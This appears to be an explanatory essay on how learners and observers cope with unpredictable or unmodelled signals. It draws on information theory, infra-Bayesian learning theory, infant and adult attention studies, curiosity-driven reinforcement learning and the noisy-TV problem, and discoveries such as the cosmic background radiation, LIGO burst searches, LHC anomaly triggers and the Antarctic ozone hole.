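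The difference is about 0.25 bits per symbol. It comes from the rule about even runs, but the counting program treats it as noise, like the rest.

Remembering recent symbols helps a learner predict the next one. After a 0, the next symbol comes from a new toss, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After a 1, there is an even chance that the 1 was the first of a pair, in which case another 1 must follow. Otherwise the next symbol comes from a new toss, so the overall probability of a 1 is 3/4. A learner that remembers one symbol can use these probabilities, and the same kind of calculation gives the best possible loss for longer memories.

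| What the learner remembers | Best average loss, bits per symbol |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the totals | 0.918 |
| The last symbol | 0.874 |
| The last two | 0.792 |
| The last three | 0.770 |
| The last four | 0.730 |
| Whether the current run of 1s is odd or even | 0.667 |

The excess over 0.667 halves with every two extra symbols but never reaches zero. However many symbols the learner remembers, they will sometimes all be 1s, and then it cannot tell whether the current run of 1s is odd or even in length. A learner that instead stores one bit, flipping it at every 1 and resetting it at every 0, does as well as possible once it has seen its first 0, which no learner that remembers only a fixed number of recent symbols can do.

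The counter's loss and the true randomness don't show what kind of memory a stream requires. Crutchfield and Feldman give the example of a stream of fair tosses in which a 1 must follow every 0. The counter's loss is again 0.918 and the true randomness 0.667, but here remembering one symbol removes the whole difference. In another example, every third symbol is 0 if the two before it match and 1 if they differ, and all the other symbols are fair tosses. The true randomness is still 0.667, but the counter loses a full bit per symbol, and so does a learner that remembers one symbol. A learner that added memory one symbol at a time until an extra symbol made no difference would stop immediately and conclude that the stream was a fair coin.

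An agent can also make the opposite error, which resembles finding patterns in noise. If it assumes the stream has a certain amount of memory, and wrongly assumes it has seen enough to know its place in the pattern, it will underestimate the randomness. For the even process, E is about 0.9 bits, and a block of two symbols has an uncertainty of 1.79 bits. An agent that took E as given and used only two-symbol blocks to solve H(L) = E + hL for h would get (1.79 − 0.9)/2, or about 0.44 bits per symbol, well below the true 0.667.

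These streams fit the modelling claim better than the quantum bits do. A rule that a learner cannot represent looks like noise to it, and the learner has no sign that anything is missing. But the table doesn't support a sharp division between what a learner models and what it fails to observe. A learner that remembers four symbols removes three-quarters of the false noise, even though the rule about even runs isn't in its hypothesis class.

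### A rule for half the bits

Now suppose the bits come in pairs and the second bit of each pair copies the first, as in 00 11 11 00 11. Somebody chooses the first bit of each pair, the *free* bit, in any way they like. The free bits might be coin tosses, a novel in binary, or a sequence that no program could produce.

It might seem enough to treat the free bits as coin tosses and learn the copying rule. The trouble is that "coin tosses" is a claim about the free bits, and if it is wrong, it can cause a learner to reject the copying rule as well. Suppose a learner has two hypotheses:

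- Copying: the free bits are fair coin tosses, and the other bits copy them.
- Mostly 1s: every bit is a 1 with probability 0.99, whatever came before.

If 95% of the free bits are 1s, the copying hypothesis loses one bit per pair, all of it on the free bit. The mostly-1s hypothesis loses about 0.03 bits on each pair of 1s and 13.3 on each pair of 0s, which averages 0.69 per pair. A learner that shifts its trust towards the better predictor will come to rely on the mostly-1s hypothesis. Then, whenever the free bit is a 0, it will give a probability of about 0.01 to a second 0, even though the second 0 is certain. The learner abandons a copying rule that never fails because the hypothesis containing that rule also makes a bad guess about the free bits.

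A third hypothesis that combines copying with 95% 1s would solve this problem. But if there are no limits on the free bits, no list of complete hypotheses is sure to contain the right one.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked whether the longest possible list would be good enough. Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that combines all computer programs and gives the shorter ones more weight. Its standard guarantee applies only if some computable rule, possibly a probabilistic one, generates the whole stream. They remark that any child would soon notice the copying, but experts had been unable for six years to settle whether Solomonoff induction would.

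When a stream mixes free bits with copies of them, one version of Solomonoff induction provably learns to predict the copies. The probability it assigns to the correct copied bit approaches 1 whatever the free bits are, and the same is true of any computable rule that fixes some of the bits in a stream. This version rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they add up to one. The original version doesn't, and it can fail to converge. Because some programs stop producing output, it reserves some probability for the stream ending, and for certain choices of free bits this reserve never shrinks to zero. The proof doesn't establish how long the learning takes, and it doesn't cover rules that only make a bit likely. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly.

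### Incomplete models

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses the same stream but changes what a hypothesis is. An ordinary hypothesis is one probability distribution over all possible streams. An incomplete model is a convex set of these distributions, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. For the copying rule, the set contains every distribution in which the second bit of each pair is certain to match the first. The free bits are coin tosses in some of these distributions and all 1s in others, so the model gives them no single probability. A learner that accepts the model is committed only to the copying rule.

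Kosoy then proves that some forecasting method learns any true model on a given list of incomplete models. The proof treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. The gamblers are betting rules, and the forecaster sets prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, which limits how much any one of them can win. Suppose the forecaster kept giving a probability of 0.8 that the second bit would match. A gambler using the copying rule could pay 0.8 each time for a ticket worth 1 if the bits match, and would gain 0.2 on every pair forever. Since the prices rule out unlimited winnings, the probability of a match has to approach 1. This gambler never bets on the free bits. The forecaster still has to price them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that those prices are good.

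The theorem holds even if whoever picks the free bits can see the forecasts and react to them. Several incomplete models can be true of the same stream, and the forecaster learns every true one on its list. Kosoy doesn't analyse how much computation the method would need.

This stream is a clearer problem for the modelling claim than the quantum bits. To use the copying rule, a learner needs each free bit to predict the next bit. It therefore has to observe every free bit accurately, even though its model predicts only that each will be a 0 or a 1. It is even unclear what learning the free bits would mean, since there may be no correct probability to compare with the agent's.

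### What an infra-Bayesian agent is guaranteed

Infra-Bayesian learning extends this idea to agents that act. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a post on Kosoy's theory, calls the hypotheses *laws*. A law restricts what can happen and leaves the agent with *Knightian uncertainty* (uncertainty without probabilities) about everything else. The agent prepares for the worst that the law allows, as though a malevolent deity called Murphy chose whatever the law leaves open. Its *regret* is the difference between what it gets and what it could have secured against Murphy if it had known the law from the start. The agent has learned if its average regret shrinks towards zero as its life gets longer.

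The post shows that agents can learn some fairly broad classes of laws in this sense. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working software implementation for finite settings.

But an agent can have low regret and still guess many of the copied bits wrong. Suppose an agent sees each free bit and then guesses its copy. It gets a point for a correct guess, and another whenever the free bit is 1, which it can't control. Murphy would make every free bit a 0, so an agent that knows the law can guarantee only one point per pair. An agent that guesses correctly after every 0 and wrongly after every 1 also always gets one point per pair, from the guess when the bits are 0 and from the free bit when they are 1. It therefore has no regret.

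The post illustrates this with a hot stove. A person who has learned that the stove burns will stop touching it, whatever else happens. An infra-Bayesian agent that expects everything outside its laws to go badly has no plan for good luck. If it finds a coin in its pocket and the rain stops, its guarantee is already met, so it "might as well celebrate by touching the hot stove". The post concludes that the general guarantees so far are "pretty weak", although better than those of classical theory, which can fail completely when no hypothesis is true.

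A commenter on the post objects that an agent might touch the stove to explore, just as early chemists did things that probably looked stupid to other people. The commenter adds that a natural algorithm would do this only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. The poster answers that this agent has finished exploring, because it has already learned that the stove always burns. The commenter concedes that low regret doesn't rule out touching the stove, and tries to find a stronger requirement that would. The first attempt fails because two laws can both be true of the same world even when no single policy is best under both.

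This problem affects the guarantee for actions but not Kosoy's forecasting theorem. In the long run, a forecaster that meets the theorem's condition must give the copied bit a probability close to 1, however pleasant the free bits are.

Computation is a further obstacle. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied agents that repeatedly choose among options, each with an unknown set of possible distributions over outcomes. She proved limits on regret for some classes of laws, but not that a learner could achieve them in a reasonable time. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found an efficient learner for a special case in which linear equations restrict the average outcome. Its total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so a hundred times as many rounds cut the average regret per round to about a tenth. If Murphy never uses some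 of the freedom that the law allows, the learner cannot discover that part of the law, but it doesn't need to.

In this special case, the options and the outcomes each form a ball. If the outcomes instead form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient learner exists unless P = NP. In that version, picking the best option is hard even for someone who knows the law. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which picking the best option is easy once the law is known, but learning is still computationally hard.

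## Infants, adults and curious programs faced with unlearnable material

The second step in the argument from survival is that an agent with limited memory and computing power picks out only what helps it predict. Psychologists have tested something close to this by giving infants and adults material with no pattern they can find and measuring how long they stay with it. Computer scientists face the same question with programs designed to explore, which can spend all their time on noise.

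### Infants listening to Russian

In *Infants avoid 'labouring in vain'* (2011), Gerken, Balcomb and Minton played Russian nouns to 30 infants aged about 17 months who heard mainly English at home. Feminine nouns took the endings *-oj* and *-u*, and masculine nouns took *-ya* and *-yem*, so a listener who had heard *polkoj* could in principle expect *polku*. Half the infants had an extra clue, because some feminine stems ended in *k* and some masculine stems in *tel*. In earlier experiments, infants of this age could learn the two groups with the clue, but neither infants nor adults could learn them without it.

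The words played for as long as the infant looked at a checkerboard on a screen, and stopped when the infant looked away for two seconds. Trials continued until the infant's looking times had fallen to less than half their initial length. Infants with the clue listened for an average of 150 seconds in total, and those without it for 84 seconds.

Gerken and colleagues call the words without the clue *subjectively* unlearnable, because they follow a rule that this learner cannot find. In a second experiment, with 30 other infants, they used *objectively* unlearnable words. They swapped the masculine and feminine endings to make "anti-Russian", then mixed it with real Russian so that any stem could take any of the four endings. Infants listened to anti-Russian alone for 115 seconds on average, and to the mixture for 64.

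Gerken and colleagues conclude that infants have some implicit measure of their own progress. Infants in the earlier experiments needed about 150 seconds of listening to learn the Russian pattern, so something must have held their attention until then. The researchers suggest it was a series of small discoveries. Over the first eight trials, infants listened longer than they had on the previous trial on about 3.5 trials on average for learnable words and 3.0 for unlearnable ones, a small difference.

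Each condition had only 15 infants, and in the second experiment another 23 cried or became fussy before finishing. No direct replication seems to have been published. Other results on how infants learn patterns have not always held up. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, a meta-analysis, found a small but reliable ability to learn rules about repeated syllables or shapes. But *ManyBabies 3*, which tested such learning in 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months across 30 laboratories, found strong evidence of no effect. Its infants were younger than Gerken's and the rules were different, so it doesn't contradict Gerken's result, but it is a reason for caution.

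Even if the result is right, it gives the modelling claim little support. Infants who heard the objectively unlearnable mixture listened to it for about a minute, and even the quickest to lose interest took 32 seconds. No single word reveals that the whole list lacks a pattern, so infants, like any agent, have to sample unlearnable material before they can turn away from it.

### Boxes that are sometimes empty

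Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven to eight months animations, each with a box that kept opening. At each opening, the box either held the same toy or was empty, and the probability of the toy appearing ranged from 0 to 1 across animations. To measure how surprising each opening was, the researchers used a simple program that starts with even odds and updates them by counting how often each outcome occurs. If the toy has appeared ten times out of ten, the program assigns a probability of 11/12 to it appearing again. Its log loss is then 0.13 bits if the toy appears and 3.58 bits if the box is empty.

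Infants were most likely to look away at openings that were either very predictable or very surprising, and least likely when the surprise was about 1.25 bits. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It was larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched toys pop up from three boxes. The same team extended the method to sounds in *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention*.

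Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid very surprising events because these may be a sign of unlearnable material. Their experiment doesn't show that infants avoid randomness, however, because an unlearnable sequence need not contain very surprising events. If the toy appears at random half the time, nobody can learn to predict it better than chance, yet each opening of the box has a surprise of about one bit, close to the level that held infants' attention best. An opening can be very surprising only if the box has been quite predictable so far, as when it is empty after ten appearances in a row. On this evidence, a series of fair coin flips should hold infants' attention rather well.

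### Adults and the random monsters

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave adults a choice between learnable tasks and a random one. They analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and immediately found out whether the guess was right. The monsters' features determined their preferences in three of the families, but in the fourth the computer picked the preferred food at random every time, so even memorising the answers didn't help.

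After 15 compulsory guesses with each of the four families, players had 250 guesses to use on any of them. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test, and told the other 186 to choose whichever families they liked.

| What determined the food | Share of choices, told to learn | Share of choices, free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
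| One feature, with another that was irrelevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features combined | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Nothing (random) | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People who were trying to learn used about 92 of their 250 guesses on the one family they could learn nothing about, probably because they scored worst on it and so it seemed to need the most practice. The others chose it about as often as if they had picked families at random. *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space* reports similar behaviour in another free-choice experiment, in which people tended to try the hardest tasks even when these were far beyond their skills.

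Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices using the player's recent accuracy with each family and the recent change in that accuracy, which they call learning progress. A model using both fitted the choices better than a model using either alone for more than 70% of players. Players who responded mainly to progress spent less time on the random family than those who responded mainly to accuracy, and they were more likely to master all three learnable families (64% against 35%). The comparison can't establish that responding to progress caused the better results, because the researchers grouped players by the choices they made.

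Other studies support the idea that people follow their own learning progress. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 children guessed where cartoon characters were hiding. They preferred characters that were new or on which they could make more progress. An earlier experiment by the same group, *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that people stayed longer with a sequence of events while they were making more progress on it. But the material in both experiments was noisy but learnable, so neither tested what people do when there is nothing to learn.

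A pattern doesn't always attract attention. *No evidence for an attentional bias towards implicit temporal regularities* describes several experiments in which one stimulus appeared at perfectly regular intervals, and people paid it no extra attention.

### The noisy TV

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it a reward. If the only reward is at the exit of a large maze, the program may wander for a very long time before reaching it. Designers therefore often add an internal reward for exploring. In one common version, the program predicts what its camera will show next and gets a larger reward when its prediction is worse. A new room brings large errors at first. As the program learns to predict the room, the errors and the reward shrink, so it can get more reward by moving on.

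If a television on one wall of the maze shows static, the program can never learn to predict the next frame, so its error stays high however long it watches. The largest lasting reward is in front of the television, and the program stays there. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) credits the name to 2018 work by Yuri Burda and colleagues, though Jürgen Schmidhuber had discussed the problem in 1991. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that a child who looked only for surprises would similarly risk getting stuck watching the pattern of raindrops.

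This program is a counterexample to the idea that a predictive agent attends only to what it can model. It constantly makes predictions, yet it spends its time looking at the one thing in the maze that it cannot predict.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

One proposed cure is to reward the program for improving its predictions. Hou and colleagues do this with two neural networks. The first predicts the next image. The second estimates how large an error the first would have made before its latest round of training. The reward is

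reward = expected log error before training − log error now

where "log" is the natural logarithm. With some made-up errors, the formula gives these rewards:

| What the program sees | Error before | Error now | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new corridor | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| A familiar corridor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Static now brings no more reward than a corridor the program already knows. The second network is included because errors vary by chance from frame to frame, so a single comparison can make the program appear to be getting worse when it is learning. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is zero exactly when the program has learned nothing.

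They first tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. A rival method, designed to estimate and subtract the noise, took about 400 steps and rewarded the two unequally for part of that time. A third method, which rewards images that differ from earlier ones, kept giving higher rewards to the random digits.

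They also used a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version a wall showed random pixels, and in another the program's "do nothing" action replaced its view with a random photograph. The new method reached an average of 1,348 places across these two versions and one without noise, about 8% more than the next best method.

The new method's advantage depends on noise. In a simpler task with a car in a valley, it covered 76.5% of the possible states when there was no noise, and four of the six other methods covered more. When one of the car's actions produced random observations, the new method's coverage fell to 67%, but this was the highest of the seven methods, and coverage by one of the others fell from 91% to 13%.

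These results make the problem less severe but do not solve it. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) objects that a change in error is only a proxy for learning. A neural network's error can stay level for a long time, or even rise, while its parameters are changing in ways that will later improve its predictions. A program rewarded for reducing its error would receive nothing during that period, just as if it were watching static, and might abandon a learnable problem just before its error began to fall. The paper proposes instead to measure how the parameter adjustment that each new example calls for relates to the running average of recent adjustments, though this is also a proxy for learning.

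Progress-seeking agents are therefore also a problem for the claim that whatever is observable is learnable. Such an agent could detect something it could learn with enough practice, but never learn it because the early practice brought no reward. A defender can reasonably reply that the claim is about what an agent could learn if it kept going, but then the claim no longer describes what agents with limited time do.

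The reward formula also shows why turning away from something doesn't mean failing to observe it. To compute a reward of zero for the static, the program has to take in many frames, compare each with its prediction and find that the errors are not shrinking. The adults who eventually gave up on the random monsters had also observed them, since they had seen the result of every guess.

### Red spades

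Where someone chooses to look is only indirect evidence of what they observe. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe and asked them directly what they saw. Some cards were the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. The researchers first showed each card for 10 milliseconds, then for longer until the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

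Students needed to see a normal card for 28 milliseconds on average to recognise it, and a trick card for 114. Even when they saw the cards for a full second, they failed to recognise about one trick card in ten. All but one of the students reported at least one trick card as a normal one, for example by calling the red six of spades a six of hearts. One student called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half the students saw at least one red trick card in a colour between the real one and the expected one, such as purple or "rusty black". The paint was not quite the right red, but only 15% reported such colours for normal red cards painted the same way.

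Some students had what Bruner and Postman call a "sense of wrongness" before they could say what was wrong. Six complained about the position of the symbols. The hearts in the top half of a card normally point down and the spades point up, so red spades look upside down to a student who takes them for hearts. Four of the six went on to recognise the card.

In this report's terms, these students had detected the oddity without identifying it. A defender of the modelling claim can fairly say that they needed a model to do so, because someone who had never seen a pack of cards would have found nothing odd. But their model was of ordinary cards, and they detected that it didn't fit the trick card. If that counts as having a model of the trick card, an agent has a model of anything that violates its expectations, and the modelling claim rules out very little.

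The students also learned quickly. Those who saw a trick card first needed an average of 360 milliseconds to recognise it. The average fell to 230 after one trick card and to 84 after two or three. Practice with normal cards alone brought no improvement, which suggests that the students had learned to expect tricks, although Bruner and Postman admit that their design could not fully separate this from general practice. Their explanation for the slow recognition, that people resist seeing what they do not expect, is less secure. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one replication of *On the Perception of Incongruity*, by Horner and Tung in 2011. Its outcome was mixed, and its findings did not fit the idea of resistance.

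### The line that people said they had missed

People busy with one task often fail to report something else in plain view, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness* and usually measure it by asking people whether they noticed anything unusual. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested whether people who answer "no" saw nothing. Their five experiments involved more than 25,000 people, each of whom had only one critical trial because the object would no longer be unexpected on a second.

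In the first experiment, people saw a cross for a fifth of a second and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared to the left or right. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had noticed nothing, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a larger version, 204 people said they were highly confident that they had noticed nothing. As a group, they still did better than chance, equivalent to about 60% correct.

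The effect was weaker when people counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges of a display while an unexpected shape crossed it for five seconds. In the last experiment, those who said they had missed the shape were only slightly better than chance at identifying its colour and form, the equivalent of about 52% and 55% correct. They were no better than chance at identifying which side it had been on.

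Some people may have seen something and said "no" to be safe. To check for this, the researchers included trials with no unexpected object. In the last experiment, about 7% of people reported an object when there was none, while 29% failed to report one that was there. Nartker and colleagues take this as evidence that people set a high standard for saying "yes". They argue that inattention may weaken awareness without removing it, although a correct guess doesn't prove that the person was aware of anything.

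The results also describe groups, so a score of 63.6% could mean that about 27% of the people knew which side the line was on and the rest guessed, or that everyone had a faint impression of it. Either way, at least some of the people whom the usual question would have classed as blind to the line had registered it.

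## Signals that scientists noticed before they had a model

The students who sensed something wrong with a red spade knew ordinary playing cards well but had no model of a trick card. Scientists have made discoveries in a similar way. Having a good model of everything else let them notice something real that they could not yet explain.

### The antenna that was too warm

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted to measure the faint radio waves from the halo of gas around our galaxy. They used a 20-foot horn-shaped antenna in Holmdel, New Jersey, which Bell had built for satellite communications. Radio astronomers normally compare a source with a patch of blank sky next to it, which cancels the noise common to both. But an observer inside the galaxy has no blank patch to compare with the halo. Penzias and Wilson had to measure the absolute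 strength of the noise, so they compared the antenna with a reference source cooled with liquid helium.

Radio engineers express the strength of noise as the temperature of an object that would give off the same amount. In *A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s*, Penzias and Wilson (1965) reported total noise of 6.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) with the antenna pointing straight up. They then subtracted the noise from every source they knew of.

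| Source | Temperature (K) | How they worked it out |
|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 6.7 ± 0.3 | Comparison with the cooled reference |
| Atmosphere | 2.3 ± 0.3 | Tilting the antenna so that it looked through more air |
| Electrical losses in the antenna | 0.8 ± 0.4 | Calculation for each of three parts |
| Ground | Less than 0.1 | Moving a small transmitter around the antenna |
| Unaccounted for | 3.5 ± 1.0 | Subtraction |

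The final uncertainty of 1.0 K is the sum of the other three, a cautious method that allows for all the errors pointing in the same direction. The remainder is still three and a half times as large. Penzias and Wilson also put aluminium tape over most of the antenna's seams in case the seams were adding noise, but the temperature stayed the same. The excess was unpolarised, equally strong in every direction, and did not change with the seasons between July 1964 and April 1965.

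Penzias and Wilson detected the radiation, measured its strength and showed that it came from all over the sky without knowing what it was. None of these steps involved any cosmology. The explanation came from a group at Princeton. In *Cosmic Black-Body Radiation*, Dicke, Peebles and colleagues (1965) proposed that the radiation was heat left over from a hot, dense early universe. Penzias and Wilson's own letter mentions this only as a possible explanation.

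Penzias and Wilson could detect the cosmic background radiation, which they measured at about 3.5 K, because their antenna picked up so little noise from the ground. An ordinary radio telescope of the time might have picked up 20 to 30 K of ground noise, according to Physics Today's *and to Penzias and Wilson for 3 K cosmic background* (1978), and a small error in estimating that noise would have hidden the 3.5 K. The radiation must have registered in many other receivers without anyone recognising it.

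In one earlier case, astronomers missed the radiation because of a mistake about the background. They had found that cyanogen molecules in interstellar space had a temperature of about 2.3 K. The University of Manchester's *Discovery of the CMB* recounts that one of them remarked on its "excellent agreement" with Arthur Eddington's theory of starlight. But the agreement was only in the total energy. The molecules absorb radiation at a wavelength of 2.64 millimetres, where Eddington's theory predicts a temperature of about a hundred-millionth of a kelvin. The measured temperature was more than a hundred million times higher than that, but nobody did the right calculation, so the discrepancy went unnoticed. A standard textbook of 1950 noted that the 2.3 K had "a very restricted meaning".

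### Searching for a wave of unknown shape

Penzias and Wilson found their signal by accident. Physicists at LIGO, a pair of gravitational-wave detectors in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, deliberately search for signals they cannot describe in advance. A gravitational wave is a ripple in spacetime that changes the relative lengths of a detector's two arms, typically by about 10⁻¹⁸ metres. Many kinds of noise have a similar effect on the data. General relativity predicts the shape of the wave from two merging black holes, so a computer can compare the data with a large bank of predicted shapes, or *templates*. Predictions are much less certain for exploding stars and don't exist for unknown sources.

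A *burst search* does without templates. The LIGO and Virgo collaborations describe one in *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016). It has five main steps:

1. A program rescales the data so that ordinary noise is equally strong at every frequency.
2. It measures the power in each small interval of time and frequency. It does this at seven resolutions, because a short crackle shows up best in short intervals and a steady tone in narrow bands of frequency.
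3. It combines the maps from the two detectors and looks for clusters with more power than the usual noise.
4. For each possible direction in the sky, it reconstructs the wave that best fits both detectors. It then compares the energy on which the detectors agree, E_c, with the energy left over, E_n, and keeps a cluster only if E_c/(E_c + E_n) is above 0.7.
5. The physicists work out how often noise alone would produce an equally strong result.

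A cluster with 90 units of shared energy and 10 of leftover energy has a ratio of 0.9 in the fourth step, so the program keeps it. A disturbance at one site that leaves 10 units of shared energy and 90 of leftover energy has a ratio of 0.1, so the program drops it.

The last step relies on the fact that a gravitational wave takes at most about 10 milliseconds to travel between the detectors. If the physicists shift one detector's record by several seconds, the two recordings of a real wave no longer line up, so any remaining match must be a coincidence. By repeating this with more than 1.6 million different shifts, they turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of 67,400 years of coincidences.

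On 14 September 2015, a burst search flagged the first gravitational wave ever detected, three minutes after it arrived. Its frequency rose with time, and no chance coincidence of that kind was as strong in the equivalent of 67,400 years of background noise. Because the search had sorted signals into three classes, the collaborations divided that period by three and reported a false-alarm rate of less than one in 22,500 years. When they repeated the calculation without a separate class for signals of rising frequency, four coincidences were stronger than the signal, and the rate rose to one in 8,400 years, which is still very low.

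The template search reported in *GW150914* (2016) gave stronger evidence than the burst search, with a false-alarm rate below one in 200,000 years. But Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, point out that the burst search found the wave without relativity's predictions about merging black holes. The burst search also shows that the template search was not just finding what it assumed, while the template search makes it less likely that the burst search had found only noise.

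The burst search sometimes detects a signal with more confidence than template searches do. *GW190521* (2020) reports a merger with a total mass about 150 times the Sun's. The burst search gave it a false-alarm rate of one in 4,900 years. One template search gave a rate of one in 829 years, and another, which had few templates for such heavy black holes, gave about one a year.

But no burst search has yet found a new kind of source. *All-sky search for short gravitational-wave bursts* (2025) covers 126 days of good data from May 2023 to January 2024. After the physicists removed the known mergers, the strongest remaining candidate was a burst at about 930 hertz on 30 August 2023. They estimated that noise would produce a signal this strong about once every 1.75 years, which gives a probability of about 18% in 126 days, so they did not claim a detection. *Constraints on gravitational waves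 from the 2024 Vela pulsar glitch* (2025) reports that another burst search found no waves from a spinning neutron star at the moment it suddenly changed speed.

Burst searches also miss some weak signals that resemble a template, because a faint wave is harder to distinguish from noise without a predicted shape to look for. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), which describes the latest additions to the catalogue of detections, lists some weak candidates that three template searches picked up and for which the burst search has no entry.

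### Collisions that nobody keeps

LIGO's physicists can reanalyze old data with a new method, but physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, have to decide almost immediately which data to keep. Bunches of protons can cross inside its detectors 40 million times a second, and *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) gives a collision rate of up to 30 million a second in the current run. At CMS, one of the large detectors, a *trigger* made of fast electronics cuts 40 million events a second to 100,000. According to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025), it has 3.8 microseconds to decide on each event and discards 99.75% of them. A second stage cuts the events that CMS stores in full to a few thousand a second.

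A conventional trigger selects events that show particular signs of interesting physics, such as high-energy jets of particles. A new particle that produced none of these signs would register in the detector, but the record would be gone a few microseconds later. This is close to what the modelling claim describes. It also illustrates the problem with an agent that keeps only what its present models can use, because nobody can learn from the discarded events.

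CMS has therefore added two triggers, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that look for anything unusual. Both rely on a type of neural network called an autoencoder, which compresses the description of a collision into a few numbers and then rebuilds the description from them. Physicists train it on randomly chosen collisions, nearly all of them ordinary, so it learns to rebuild ordinary collisions well and tends to do badly on others. *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation"* (2026) describes the 2025 version of AXOL1TL, which scores each collision by adding up the squares of the errors. If the true values are 5, 2 and 1, an output of 5, 2 and 0 gives a score of 1, while an output of 3, 3 and 4 gives 4 + 1 + 9 = 14 and makes the trigger more likely to keep the collision. An early version had to decide within 50 nanoseconds, which left no time for rebuilding, so it calculated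 the score from the compressed numbers alone. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) reports that ATLAS, another detector at the LHC, has a similar project called GELATO.

*Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that the two CMS triggers selected more than four billion events in 2024. Known particles such as the Z boson stand out clearly among the events AXOL1TL selected, although it was not trained to look for them. Physicists have not yet searched these events for new particles. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) found that both triggers tended to give higher scores to collisions that produced more objects. They could therefore miss a new particle that decayed into only a few ordinary-looking ones.

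CMS physicists have also used anomaly detection on stored data. Three of the five methods that Vami describes train a program to tell two mixtures of collisions apart, where one might contain more of an unknown signal. If neither contains a signal, the program has no real difference to learn. In data from 2016 to 2018, none of the five methods found an excess above three standard deviations, and the largest was 2.9.

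To check that this approach could find something real, the physicists used it on the top quark without telling the program which collisions contained one. The program picked out a clear group of jets (sprays of particles). The physicists then studied what set these jets apart and identified them as coming from top quarks, because they had a mass of about 173 GeV (a unit of mass in particle physics), contained a b quark and had three branches.

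In simulations, all five methods were more sensitive than a search that ignored the internal structure of jets, but less sensitive than one designed for the right signal. A filter for jets with two branches helped when the signal's jets had two branches, but did worse than no filter when they had three. A detailed model of the signal therefore helps only if it is roughly correct.

### The low ozone readings

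In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, NASA scientists Bhartia and McPeters (2018) reject as misinformation a popular story about how the hole in the ozone layer was found. According to the story, NASA's computers threw away satellite readings of the hole because the values looked too low to be true, and NASA found them only after British scientists had announced the discovery in May 1985. If the story were true, it would be a good example of an observer missing a signal because of its model.

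The program had trouble with low values. It estimated the total ozone above a place using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units (100 units would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level). It could not reliably process measurements far outside this range, so it flagged them. Processing ran about nine months behind, and the readings from October 1983 went through only in June 1984. There were so many flags over Antarctica that the team noticed the problem within hours and analysed it within days.

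They first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its design lifetime, but soon ruled that out. Next they compared its readings with measurements from the ground. The only Antarctic ground data available to them came from a South Pole station, which had reported about 300 units, a normal value and about twice what the satellite had found (RealClimate, 2017). The station's value was wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake, and its scientists later retracted it. The British station at Halley Bay had correct readings but did not send them to the archive that NASA used.

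New readings from the South Pole in October 1984 matched the satellite data, and in December the NASA team submitted a summary of its results to a conference. Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, but if the December date is right, NASA knew about the low values five months before the British paper appeared. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, says in its history that the British and Japanese scientists still published first. The satellite data then showed how far the depletion extended.

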